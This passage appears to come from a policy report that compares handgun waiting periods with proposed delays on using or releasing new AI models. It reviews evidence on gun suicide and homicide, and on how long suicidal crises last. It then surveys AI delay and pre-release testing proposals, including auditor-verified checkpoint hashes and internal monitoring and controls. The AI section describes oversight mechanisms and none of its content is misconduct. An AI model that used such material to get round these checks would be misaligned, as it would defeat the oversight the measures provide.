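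With this method, the repeal added 0.11 handgun suicides per 100,000 people a month, an increase of about 30% (p = 0.046, which means that a result this strong would occur about one time in 22 if the repeal had no effect). That is about 1.3 a year, close to Oliphant's 1.1. (Powell's table credits Indiana and Mississippi with more than half of the estimate, though neither is among the eight comparison states, so some labels are probably wrong.)

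The 30% increase in handgun suicides is surprisingly large for the loss of a two-day wait, especially compared with the 6.5% rise in all gun suicides. Some people may have used a handgun instead of a rifle. Death records also have a separate category for guns of unspecified type, and officials may have begun to name the weapon more often, which would raise the handgun count without any additional deaths. Neither change would affect the total for all guns, so the 6.5% figure is more reliable.

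Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*, used county data from 1959 to 2019 to study adoptions and repeals of waiting periods. They estimated that adopting one reduces gun suicides by 12%, or 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people, and that repealing one increases them by 4.5%.

There are good reasons to doubt the 12% figure. The researchers report a fall of 14.4 per 100,000 among white people, who make up most of the population, which is incompatible with a fall of 0.92 in the whole population. They acknowledge that the estimates for some groups are large enough to need scrutiny. Their comparison group also includes states that were under the federal wait from 1994. They argue that most of these states stopped enforcing it soon after the Supreme Court's 1997 ruling, but police in nearly all the affected states kept checking buyers.

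After repeal, suicides by other methods rose by 12.6%, much more than gun suicides did. A handgun waiting period doesn't restrict hanging or poisoning, so something else was probably raising suicide in those states, and it may also explain the rise in gun suicides. Among people aged 55 and over, gun suicides fell by 5.1% after repeal.

Another 2026 study, by Goh and colleagues, linked waiting periods to 13% lower gun suicide rates between 1981 and 2024. According to Psychiatric News' *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry*, the study was cross-sectional and could not establish that the laws caused the difference. Comparing states is especially risky on this subject because, as *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* explains, places with strict gun laws tend to have fewer guns and would probably have fewer gun suicides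 even without the laws.

### The estimates side by side

The table gives the percentage change in deaths when a state has a wait, except in the rows marked "repeal", where it gives the change after the wait ends. A dash means there is no estimate to report.

| Study | Evidence | Gun suicide | Other or total suicide | Homicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | State laws, 1970–2014 | −7% to −11% | Total: −2% to −7% | Gun homicide: −17% |
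| Edwards and colleagues | State laws, 1990–2013 | −2% to −5% | Other: no significant rise | No significant change |
| Koenig and Schindler | Sales surge, 2012–2013 | – | – | −2% |
| Donohue and colleagues | County data, 1987–2019 | −3.3% (ages 21–34: −6.1%) | Other: no effect | – |
| Arnold and Priestley, from ICPSR | County data, 1991–2019 | −5% | Total: −2% | – |
| Hadah and colleagues, adoption | County data, 1959–2019 | −12% | Other: +0.6% | – |
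| Hadah and colleagues, repeal | County data, 1959–2019 | +4.5% | Other: +12.6% | – |
| Oliphant, repeal | Wisconsin, 1999–2020 | +6.5% | – | – |
| Powell, repeal | Wisconsin, 2002–2019 | Handguns only: +30% | – | – |
| Goh and colleagues, from Psychiatric News | Cross-section, 1981–2024 | −13% | – | – |

Every estimate in the gun suicide column is a reduction, but the size of the reduction matters for policy. Edwards and colleagues estimate that extending delays to every state would save roughly 400 lives a year, while Hadah and colleagues credit waiting periods with preventing about 3,000 deaths a year. The larger figure matches a fall of 0.92 per 100,000 across the entire US population, though only some states have a waiting period.

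### Why the suicide results agree better

Homicide rates are much noisier than suicide rates. In the fullest model that Luca and colleagues used for 1970 to 2014, the standard error for gun homicide is about four times that for gun suicide. An estimated drop in gun homicides would have to be about 13% to be statistically significant, compared with little more than 3% for gun suicides. If the true effect on homicide were 5%, most studies of this kind would find no significant change, and the few that found one would overestimate it. A modest real effect could therefore produce both the 17% finding and the finding of no significant change.

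The small number of law changes makes this worse. By Donohue and colleagues' count, 21 states had introduced waits by the early 1990s, the other 29 got one on the same date in 1994, and 16 later dropped theirs at just seven different times. When 29 states change together, the effect of anything else that happened to them in the same years can look like an effect of the law.

Homicide rates fell nationally after peaking in the early 1990s, but they fell more steeply in some states than in others. A state that had a new waiting period and a steep fall will make waiting periods look effective, whether or not they caused the fall. Adjusting for a straight-line trend in each state doesn't solve this, because homicide rates rose and then fell. Suicide rates changed more gradually.

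Edwards and colleagues found another reason for caution when they tested whether past death rates predicted which states would adopt a delay. Past suicide rates predicted adoption in only two of 27 versions of the test, about what chance would produce, but past homicide rates predicted it in 12, with lower-homicide states more likely to adopt a delay. If homicide was already trending more favorably in those states, the comparison would wrongly attribute that difference to the delay.

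States also tend to pass gun laws in groups. A state may adopt a waiting period along with a background check, a permit requirement or a safe-storage rule, and Hadah and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may capture the combined effect of such laws. This problem affects both the suicide and homicide results, but probably the homicide results more, because background checks exist largely to keep guns from people with criminal records, and a suicidal buyer with a clean record will pass one.

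The estimates for both outcomes also depend on the statistical model. Changing the model lowered the suicide estimate from 7% to 3.3% in Donohue and colleagues' data, and adding state trends lowered Luca and colleagues' estimate from 7% to 1%. State trends alone can't explain the disagreement over homicide, because Luca and colleagues and Edwards and colleagues both tried them and still reached different answers. The two teams also used different years and controls.

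The six studies' agreement on suicide also calls for some caution, because they mostly analysed the same national death records and many of the same changes in the law, so they are not six independent tests. Wisconsin's repeal comes closest to a separate test, and its result agrees with the others.

### How RAND rates the evidence

RAND, a research organisation, spent ten years grading the evidence on 18 types of gun policy. Its grades describe how strong the evidence is rather than how large the effect is. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) gives the same grade for two outcomes:

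| Outcome | RAND's grade for waiting periods |
|---|---|
| Gun suicides | Moderate evidence of a reduction |
| Total homicides | Moderate evidence of a reduction |

RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) lists "moderate" as the second-highest grade. That edition placed laws on children's access to guns, concealed carrying and "stand your ground" self-defence in the highest grade. In January, RAND (2026) announced its final scheduled edition, which draws on 207 studies. The finding it singled out as stronger was that permit laws may reduce homicides. We Are The Mighty, a website for military readers, lists waiting periods among the policies that the new edition associates with fewer suicides and some reduction in homicides.

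The homicide evidence seems to deserve a lower grade than the gun suicide evidence, though the two were graded equally. It rests heavily on one team's analysis of state laws, with some support from the sales surge, and Edwards and colleagues found no significant effect on homicide. Several teams using different methods have found a reduction in gun suicide, and most of the work since 2020 has added to that evidence.

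## How does a wait prevent a death, and when is it too short?

A wait prevents a death most directly when someone tries to buy a gun to use within days and changes their mind while waiting. Probably fewer than one in ten gun suicides involve a gun bought that recently. Many suicidal crises pass within hours or days, so a short wait could save a good share of these buyers. But it does nothing for someone who already has a gun at home, and little for someone who buys one now and reaches a crisis next year. This is the main reason state waiting periods seem to reduce gun suicides by only a few per cent.

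### Three ways a wait can work

A wait prevents a death most directly through the cooling-off effect. According to *When to quit*, a paper on depression and attempted suicide, if a person in crisis doesn't act at once, the distress may subside, someone else may step in, or the person may find another way to cope. The buyer may still collect the gun when the wait ends, but Edwards and colleagues point out in their draft that a buyer whose crisis has passed will probably keep the gun and eventually die of something else.

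Other people can step in only if they have some warning. People who die by gun suicide are more likely to have talked about suicide in their last month than to have sought help, according to Rutgers Health's *People Who Die by Suicide With a Firearm*. A wait of a few days gives a friend or relative who heard them more time to act.

A wait can also lead people to give up on buying a gun, as seems to have happened during the sales surge of 2012 and 2013. Edwards and colleagues call this the "fewer guns" effect. It could have a wider effect than cooling off, because a gun that nobody buys can't later pass to someone else through a relative, a private sale or a theft. But Edwards and colleagues doubt that the effect is large, since a short delay probably doesn't deter many buyers.

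Finally, a wait gives officials time to find a record that bars the sale. Instant checks now find most of these records without a wait, and many suicidal buyers have no such record anyway. In *Association between handgun purchase and mortality from firearm injury*, Grassel, Wintemute and colleagues thought screening buyers for suicide risk would be difficult. They saw more promise in a California rule that temporarily stops people from buying guns after an involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital.

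### How long suicidal crises last

Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, interviewed 82 patients at a hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of a suicide attempt. They asked how long before the attempt the patients had first thought of suicide in that episode. Forty-eight per cent said ten minutes or less, and a smaller group said at least a day. For 74%, the time from decision to attempt was ten minutes or less.

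Other interviews give similar results. In Houston, researchers spoke to 153 people aged 13 to 34 who had survived nearly fatal attempts. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Duration of Suicidal Crises* reports that 71% had acted within about an hour of deciding, 16% had taken two to eight hours, and 13% a day or more. In India, Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues' *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters* found a median of 30 minutes, with about a quarter of people taking more than two hours.

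A one-day wait may be too short for many suicidal gun buyers, although these figures seem to suggest that it would outlast most crises. Someone who acts within ten minutes of the first thought has no time to go to a gun shop, choose a gun and fill in the forms. Suppose that 90 of every 100 suicidal people have an intention that lasts two hours on average, while the other ten have one that lasts 30 days on average. If it takes a day to decide to buy a gun and get to the shop, almost everyone who arrives still intending to die will be from the group of ten. The average crisis among gun buyers could therefore last weeks, even if most crises last only a few hours.

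Suicidal buyers may also be more determined than most people who attempt suicide. In Innsbruck, 77% of patients whose crisis had lasted more than ten minutes were in the upper half of scores on a standard scale of suicidal intent, compared with 31% of those who had acted faster.

All three studies also rely on survivors' memories. Few people survive a gun suicide attempt, so such interviews include few people who used guns. Deisenhammer and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether fatal attempts develop in the same way.

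In *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues avoided the problem of memory by asking people about their thoughts as they had them. Over 42 days, 105 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts answered questions on their phones, sometimes every ten minutes. States of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. With questions several hours apart, a period of severe desire to die appeared to last 9.5 hours, but adding the ten-minute questions reduced the estimate to 1.4 hours.

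But these states often come back. The typical participant had experienced suicidal thoughts on 1,825 days of their life, or five years in total. Even among participants who rarely had suicidal intent, 26 had 67 episodes of it between them in about six weeks. *Prevalence, Onset, and Course of Suicidal Behavior Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, a study from Germany, found that two-thirds of young people with suicidal thoughts had them for more than a year, and three-quarters had more than one episode.

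The harm window therefore depends on what one measures. A five-day wait outlasts a three-hour peak but not a vulnerability that continues for years, and the buyer will have the gun when the next peak comes. Getting through one crisis still matters a great deal. Edwards and colleagues cite research showing that the vast majority of people who survive a suicide attempt later die of another cause.

A brief crisis is also different from an impulsive personality. The Innsbruck patients who acted quickly did not score significantly higher on a test of impulsiveness. Donohue and colleagues attribute the larger effect of waits on young adults to impulsiveness, but they define an impulsive suicide as one that a delay in access could prevent. Their result shows that young buyers respond more to a delay, which could have several causes.

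### People who already have a gun or use another method

A wait can't keep a gun from someone who already owns one. *Machine Learning Analysis of Handgun Transactions to Predict Firearm Suicide Risk* examined California's sales records from 1996 to 2015. Among 983 buyers who died by gun suicide within a year of a purchase, about 30% had bought a handgun before, compared with 61% of other buyers. Those who died were therefore more likely to be first-time buyers, but a wait would probably have made little difference to the 30% who had bought one before.

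Someone without a gun may be able to get round a wait by using a relative's or a friend's. In their draft, Edwards and colleagues sorted states by the number of background checks per person, a rough measure of how many guns people buy. Waits reduced gun suicides most in the half of states with the fewest checks and had no clear effect in the rest. This is consistent with waits being easier to get round where guns are common, but the researchers warn that each group contains few changes in the law.

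They also found the largest effect in the quarter of states that spent least per person on mental health, and suggest that a wait matters most where people get little other help. But that quarter includes California, Texas, Florida, New York and several other large states, and the longest study of state laws also found larger effects in large states. The result may therefore reflect population more than mental health services.

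A wait can save lives even if people switch to another method, because most people who attempt suicide by other means survive. About 90% of gun attempts end in death, compared with fewer than 5% of attempts by all other methods combined, according to Rutgers Health. If these averages applied to suicidal gun buyers, and every buyer switched methods, about one person would die by another method for every 18 gun deaths that the wait prevented.

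The averages probably don't apply to someone buying a gun. The figure for other methods includes many attempts by people with weak or mixed intentions, and a gun buyer may be more determined. In Ludwig and Cook's estimates for older Americans, other methods replaced about two-fifths of the prevented gun suicides. Those estimates are very uncertain, but they are a reason not to assume that substitution is negligible.

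### When handgun buyers die

Buyers face the highest risk of gun suicide soon after they get the gun. Wintemute and colleagues (1999) studied 238,292 people who bought handguns in California in 1991. In the first week after purchase, these buyers died by gun suicide at 57 times the rate of the state's general population, according to UC Davis, where the researchers worked. Over the next five years, their risk was still at least twice that of the general population.

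The absolute risk is low, however. *Machine Learning Analysis of Handgun Transactions to Predict Firearm Suicide Risk* covers 1.95 million California buyers, of whom 2,614, or about one in 750, died by gun suicide within a year of a purchase. A wait therefore delays a great many people who were never in danger.

In *The Association Between the Purchase of a Handgun and Homicide or Suicide*, Cummings and Koepsell compared each of 353 people who had died by suicide and 117 homicide victims with five similar people. Buying a handgun from a licensed dealer was associated with 1.9 times the risk of suicide and 2.2 times the risk of homicide. Both risks stayed elevated for more than five years.

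The homicide figure is about victims, so it doesn't measure how often buyers kill. Neither does the finding by Grassel and colleagues that 2.4% of the people killed with guns in California in 1998 had bought a handgun in the previous three years. The cooling-off argument is about buyers who become killers, and none of these studies counted them. The evidence on suicide is much more useful because the victim and the buyer are the same person. Grassel and colleagues found that 14% of the people who died by gun suicide had bought a handgun in the three years before their death, and 11% in the year before.

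The most detailed evidence on timing comes from *Handgun ownership and suicide in California* (Studdert and colleagues, 2020), which followed 26.3 million adults with no earlier handgun purchase on record for up to 12 years. About 676,000 of them acquired a handgun during the study, and 1,200 of these new owners died by gun suicide. Times in the table start at the application to buy, so they include California's ten-day waiting period. A person-year is one person followed for one year.

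| Time since application | Gun suicides | Share of the 1,200 | Rate per 100,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 (the wait) | 1 | 0.1% | 5 |
| Days 11–30 | 172 | 14% | 471 |
| Days 31–90 | 154 | 13% | 147 |
| Days 91–365 | 251 | 21% | 61 |
| Day 366 to 3 years | 309 | 26% | 46 |
| 4–6 years | 194 | 16% | 19 |
| 7–12 years | 119 | 10% | 14 |

The rate among people without a handgun was about 3 per 100,000.

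One buyer died by gun suicide during the ten-day wait, nine on the first day they could collect the gun, and 102 in the week after that. Some of those who died after the wait may have become suicidal only after they applied. Others had probably intended suicide throughout, so ten days was too short for them. The single death during the wait also suggests that few suicidal buyers got another gun in the meantime.

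The table can't show how many buyers changed their minds, because we don't know how many would have died in the first ten days if they had taken the gun home at once. Grassel and colleagues had earlier raised the same doubt, warning that a cooling-off period might only delay suicides. The yearly death counts in the studies of state laws are better evidence on this point.

If the danger is greatest just after buyers get the gun and then continues for years, a five-day wait can mainly affect the early peak. It may save someone whose wish to die passes within those five days, but not someone who buys a gun for protection and becomes suicidal after losing a job two years later, unless the delay puts that person off buying. In California, 52 per cent of the new owners' gun suicides happened after the first year.

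### How much of the risk comes from the gun

Some buyers would have been at high risk of suicide even without a gun. The National Academies' *Firearms and Violence* (2005) gives two reasons why comparing buyers with other people can mislead. Some people buy a gun because they are already planning suicide. A factor such as social isolation or mistrust of others may also make someone more likely both to buy a gun and to die by suicide.

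Some direct evidence suggests that new buyers are more likely than other people to have suicidal thoughts. *The Association of Suicidal Ideation With Firearm Purchasing* surveyed 6,401 adults about purchases during a surge in gun sales. About 21% of the people who bought a gun in the surge reported suicidal thoughts in the past month, compared with 12% of people without guns and 7% of other gun owners.

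Studdert and colleagues nevertheless make a good case that the gun itself adds to the risk. After adjustment for age, sex, race and neighbourhood, new owners' overall suicide rate was 3.7 times that of people without handguns. The whole excess came from gun suicides, since owners had a lower rate of suicide by other methods than people without handguns. A hidden difference between the groups could explain the result only if it were very large, for example if it multiplied the risk of suicide by six and were six times as common among owners.

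The researchers think suicidal intent probably explains part of the early spike but is a less plausible explanation for deaths years later. This limits what a wait can do. A wait can delay the early deaths, but many of the people who die early came to the shop already intending to die. Whether they survive depends on how long that intention lasts and what else they might do. The gun probably accounts for more of the later risk, which comes long after the wait has ended.

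An abandoned purchase is the exception, because it removes the later risk too. New owners in California died by suicide at a rate of about 48 per 100,000 a year. If the gun caused the entire adjusted difference, it would account for about 35 of those deaths, so a wait that led 100,000 people never to buy a handgun would prevent about 35 suicides a year for as long as the difference lasted. That estimate is probably too high, because people who give up over a short delay may be the ones who least wanted a gun. It also assumes a large number of abandoned purchases, equal to about a seventh of all the new owners in the study.

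### Why the effect is only a few per cent

A simple illustration shows how these limits combine. Suppose a suicidal buyer's intention is equally likely to end on any day, and that such intentions last *T* days on average. After *D* days, the share of buyers who still intend to act is exp(−*D*/*T*), where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. A wait of *D* days therefore outlasts this share of intentions:

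share outlasted = 1 − exp(−*D*/*T*)

If a wait is five days and intentions last two days on average, *D*/*T* is 2.5 and exp(−2.5) is about 0.08, so the wait outlasts 92% of intentions. It outlasts 15% if the average is 30 days and 1.4% if the average is a year.

The next step is to multiply by the share of gun suicides that involve a newly bought gun. Edwards and colleagues cite two local studies that traced the guns. In Tennessee and Washington, about 5% of people who died by gun suicide had got the gun within the previous two weeks. In New Hampshire, at least 8% had got it within the last week. The illustration uses 6%.

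Some of the people a wait keeps from using a gun will die by another method instead. If that happens in 20% of cases, 80% of the prevented gun suicides are lives saved. The 20% is an assumption, chosen to fall between the very low substitution that average survival rates imply and the 40% in Ludwig and Cook's central estimates.

| Average intention | Share a five-day wait outlasts | Fall in gun suicides (× 6%) | Lives saved, as a share of gun suicides (× 80%) |
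|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 92% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| 30 days | 15% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 365 days | 1.4% | 0.08% | 0.07% |

Even in the most favourable row, gun suicides fall by only 5.5%, because 94% of them don't involve a newly bought gun. Guns account for about half of all US suicides, so preventing 4.4% of gun suicides would reduce total suicides by about 2.2%. Both reductions are close to those in the better state studies.

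The fall in gun suicides gives a rough idea of how long buyers' intentions last. Donohue and colleagues estimate a fall of 3.3%. If new guns account for 6% of gun suicides, a five-day wait would have to outlast 55% of intentions to produce that fall, and the average intention would last about six days. If new guns account for 5% or 8%, the average is about five or nine days. These are guesses, since actual waits vary in length and some of the fall may come from abandoned purchases. But they are much longer than the hours that survivors and phone-survey respondents report, as one would expect if only people with longer crises reach the shop.

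The 6% is also the most that cooling off could reduce gun suicides, even if the wait were long enough for every suicidal intention to pass. Some state studies report falls of 12% or more, which would require many abandoned purchases, a much higher share of suicides involving new guns, or some cause other than the wait.

The same reasoning makes the largest homicide estimate, a 17% fall in gun homicides, hard to explain by cooling off alone. Only 21% of the convicted felons in the survey described earlier had got their latest handgun from a shop. If killers are similar, about four in five of those with shop-bought guns would have to be people who bought them for a killing within days and would have given up the idea during a wait. That seems very unlikely. If the 17% is right, most of the fall must have come from purchases that never happened, including purchases of guns that would later have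 reached criminals by other routes.

### Whether a longer wait would save more people

In the illustration, a longer wait outlasts more intentions, but each extra day adds less than the one before. The table shows the share of intentions that each length of wait outlasts.

| Wait | Average intention 2 days | 6 days | 30 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 63% | 28% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 5 days | 92% | 57% | 15% | 1.4% |
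| 14 days | 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 3.8% |

If intentions last two days on average, extending a wait beyond five days adds little. If they last 30 days on average, a 14-day wait outlasts more than twice as many intentions as a five-day wait, but most still last longer than the wait.

Researchers have not found this pattern in actual deaths. Edwards and colleagues tested whether waits of a week or longer had any additional effect on suicide and found none. They also tried other ways of measuring length and got generally similar results. They conclude that lawmakers could reduce the burden on ordinary buyers by avoiding very long delays. The shortest wait in their data was 48 hours, longer than most of the crises that survivors describe.

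*Waiting to Act* (Macapagal, 2023) measured each wait in days, from two to 14, using state data for 2000 to 2019. The length of the wait had no significant relationship with suicide, but neither did having a wait at all. The study starts after the Brady interim period, so it leaves out the largest changes in the law. So few states added or dropped a wait in those years that the study could easily have missed a real effect of a few per cent.

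These findings don't show that two days work as well as 14. Edwards and colleagues urge caution because their estimate for long waits depends on changes in only a few states. The likely difference is also too small for such data to detect. If new guns account for 6% of gun suicides, the largest possible gap between a two-day and a 14-day wait in the illustration is about 3.7 percentage points, which occurs when intentions last about six days. The longest study of state laws needed a fall of just over 3% to detect any effect of having a wait, even though it could compare all the states that had one with all those that didn't. A comparison of long waits with short ones would need a larger gap because it would rely on far fewer changes.

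Gun suicides in Wisconsin rose after the state repealed its 48-hour wait, which is some evidence that even two days can help. No state provides an equally good test of whether a 14-day wait works better than a two-day one.

California's figures give a rough upper limit on the share of gun suicides that a much longer wait could prevent. Studdert and colleagues recorded 6,691 gun suicides among everyone they followed, including people who never bought a handgun. Of these, 172, or 2.6%, were new owners who died between day 11 and day 30. Extending the state's wait from ten days to 30 could have kept the new gun from those 172 people at the time they died, but some would have died later or by another method. The share for the whole state would probably be smaller, because the study left out people who already had a handgun when it began.

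## What waiting periods for AI models exist or have been proposed?

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait seems to be the only fixed waiting period for AI models now in use. It delays the company's own use of a new model for one kind of research, not its release. Amodei's proposed legal wait would work the same way. Several bills in the US Congress would give federal reviewers time with a model before the public gets it, but none has become law. California, New York and Illinois require disclosure but not a delay.

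The AI delays differ in what they block, when they start, how long they last and who can shorten or extend them.

### Waits before a new model may help to build the next one

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) explains that the wait stops only capabilities research, meaning work to make future models more capable, so safety and security teams may use the model straight away.

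An engineer could therefore use the model on the first day to search the company's systems for security holes, but would have to wait two weeks before using it to design a better training method. Some work is harder to classify. Code that filters training data, for example, could make the next model safer or more capable.

Anthropic can change the rule at any time. Parekh reports that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and The Straits Times adds that the wait may grow longer over time. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company has given staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. They could in principle notice if researchers started before the wait ended.

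Amodei wants the law to require a wait when a frontier model has "significantly greater capabilities", so a minor update would presumably not trigger it. For 60 to 90 days, no one could use the model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, and a government agency could later lengthen the wait "substantially". *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the terms in full. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the idea but wants a longer wait, partly because the group's modelling suggests that this one would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months.

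Amodei calls the proposal an early outline of possible legislation, so there is no bill to compare it with yet. Parekh notes that it would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

The proposed legal wait is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. The Straits Times sees this as a sign of commercial pressure on AI developers. That is plausible, but another, simpler reason is that a law would delay every US competitor at once, while a voluntary wait delays only the company that adopts it. Lotz quotes Amodei as saying leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose much of its lead.

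Both delay internal use of a model rather than its release. If a developer finished a model on 1 March and no other rule applied, it could sell access to the public on 2 March, but its own capabilities researchers would have to wait until 15 March under Anthropic's rule or until 30 April under a 60-day law. Its customers might include other AI developers, who could use the model to improve their own. Anthropic's rule wouldn't cover those customers because it applies only to Anthropic's research, but Amodei's legal wording could, because it restricts what anyone may do with the model.

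*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and romeo, 2026) makes the same distinction between "internal-only" limits and "uniform" ones, which also apply to use outside the company.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which are filters meant to detect and block dangerous uses. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, Amodei says that the filters were not yet good enough for more capable models and that the pause has delayed some launches. The pause has no end date, and Anthropic will decide when the filters meet the standard it set.

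The same passage describes a conditional delay on internal use. Anthropic limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. The limit seems to have been broader than the 14-day rule, which applies only to capabilities research.

News reports have sometimes confused these measures with the six-week delay in training. CyberScoop describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing Anthropic's latest model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Lotz both report that the company delayed training, which The Straits Times says moved from November to January. The delay probably did apply to training, because Amodei describes the pause on releases as a separate step in his essay.

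Developers and governments have already delayed some AI releases. By July 2026, Anthropic had kept its Claude Mythos model from the public for four months, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a note published that month. The US government had meanwhile delayed another Anthropic model, Claude Fable, by placing export controls on it. So, at least in some circumstances, a government can delay a particular model without a general waiting-period law.

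The note's main argument is that delaying release can be a mistake unless the developer also delays further development and its own use of the model. Otherwise the developer keeps working with a capability that outsiders can't examine.

### Anna Wang's proposal, step by step

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) proposes a minimum testing period before a company may widely use a new model internally. The minimum would start at ten days and might rise to 90.

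The proposal relies on checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training, and hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from a file. Changing the file even slightly produces a different hash. If a developer files a checkpoint's hash with an auditor, the auditor can later confirm that the model in use matches that checkpoint without ever holding the weights.

Suppose a legislature has set the wait at ten days. A developer is training a model, and on 1 March one of its checkpoints proves substantially more capable than the last model that completed its wait. The rule now covers the whole model family. The developer files the checkpoint's hash with the auditor that day, which starts the wait. Staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing until 11 March, and for other work after that.

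Training can continue during the wait, because the rule doesn't count further training of a checkpoint's own weights as internal use. If the developer files a better checkpoint on 8 March, staff may use it from 18 March. A developer that filed a checkpoint every week would therefore always have a cleared model between 10 and 17 days old, so its staff could keep working with a slightly older version.

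Wang considers blocking the training of the next checkpoint as well, but gives two reasons against it. Developers would have an incentive to save fewer checkpoints for testing. Better training methods would also accumulate during the pause, so the next model might improve more suddenly once training resumed.

The proposal includes several rules for difficult cases:

- A minimum level of capability keeps harmless models outside the rule.
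- A developer that says a model is not covered, and later finds that it is, pays a penalty.
- In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early, but only to respond to a specific incident. A harmful model might already be causing damage, for example, and the developer might have just trained a version that could counter it. The legislature or a standards body then confirms or revokes the decision.

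Wang would lengthen the wait over time because more capable models may have problems that short tests miss. Some appear only when many copies of a model work together, a task runs for a long time, or a model keeps memories between tasks.

This rule would block more than Anthropic's, which stops only capabilities research. For its first ten days, a model also could not write ordinary company software or answer staff questions. The starting date would be easier to verify because the auditor has a record of it. But a hash can't show that nobody used the checkpoint before the developer filed it, so an auditor would also need access to usage records, or someone inside the company who could check them.

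Other proposals would go further. Wang cites an AI Futures Project idea under which only models trained at least nine months earlier could assist AI research. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, would let developers use only publicly released models for their internal research. A developer could start using a new model as soon as it released it, so a four-month release delay would also delay internal use by four months. This would prevent the situation that *Beware delaying public deployment* warns about, but it would also give a company that wanted to use its new model for research a reason to release it too early. Brinton concedes that the rule would not slow development enough by itself.

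### Bills that would give federal reviewers time before release

A bill in Congress, Senator Mark Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, would set a fixed wait before release. Developers would have to give a frontier model's weights to the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. They could use the model internally during that time, because the deadline applies only to release.

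A company that failed to comply would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, or at least $36.5 million for a full year. This may be too little to deter the largest developers, since Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay.

Another Senate bill would have given federal reviewers access to models 45 days before release, but opponents blocked it in September 2026. On the same day, the White House issued a voluntary accord. Amodei calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and says it supports steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

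Other proposals have no fixed period. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge such a decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The senators had not yet published the bill's text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

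Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would make federal review mandatory for the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill's 90-day period is the government's deadline for setting up the review programme after the law passes, not a waiting period for models. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee in September 2025.

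Federal testing before release still seems to be voluntary. By June 2026, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ-Roll Call. Amodei was still calling for mandatory testing on 30 November. A developer can give the government several weeks with a model before releasing it, but doesn't have to.

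A federal law might also prevent states from setting waiting periods. The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft would override state AI laws, and Mollenkamp describes a House draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Lotz reports that Amodei wants a federal bill to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. Overriding state laws could affect later research as well as safety, since studies of handgun waits were possible largely because some states had waits when others did not.

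### State and European laws

California's SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check what they report. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe this approach in *Trust but Verify* and say it has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as based on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are companies' published accounts of how they will assess and control the risks of their models.

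These laws set deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents, but the deadlines don't require developers to wait before releasing a finished model. New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident when its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and California already gives them 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Disclosure could still slow a release if a company needs time to do the testing it has promised.

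The European Union comes closer to recommending a wait. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, calls at least 20 business days appropriate for testing most of the serious risks it covers. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes this advice and notes that AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, gives the same figure.

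The 20 days are a guide to how long testing should take. A developer could presumably run some of the tests on a nearly finished version and then release the model less than four weeks after training ends.

According to the same source, OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before releasing the model on 7 August. This was apparently the longest documented period of outside access among recent models. METR actively tested the model for only three of those four weeks. OpenAI may have run its own tests for longer, but a law requiring 45 days of outside access would have changed its schedule.

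### Waits for individual users

Applicants to the Anthropic and OpenAI cyber access programmes described earlier wait only as long as the review takes, so neither programme has an access wait in the strict sense.

A developer could turn this kind of check into an access wait by opening access a week after approving an applicant, which would resemble New Mexico's seven-day handgun wait. It is unclear whether any developer does this for cyber or biology capabilities.

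### The AI delays side by side

A dash means that the accounts of the proposal give no rule on that point.

| Delay | What it blocks | Clock starts | Length | Who can end or extend it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
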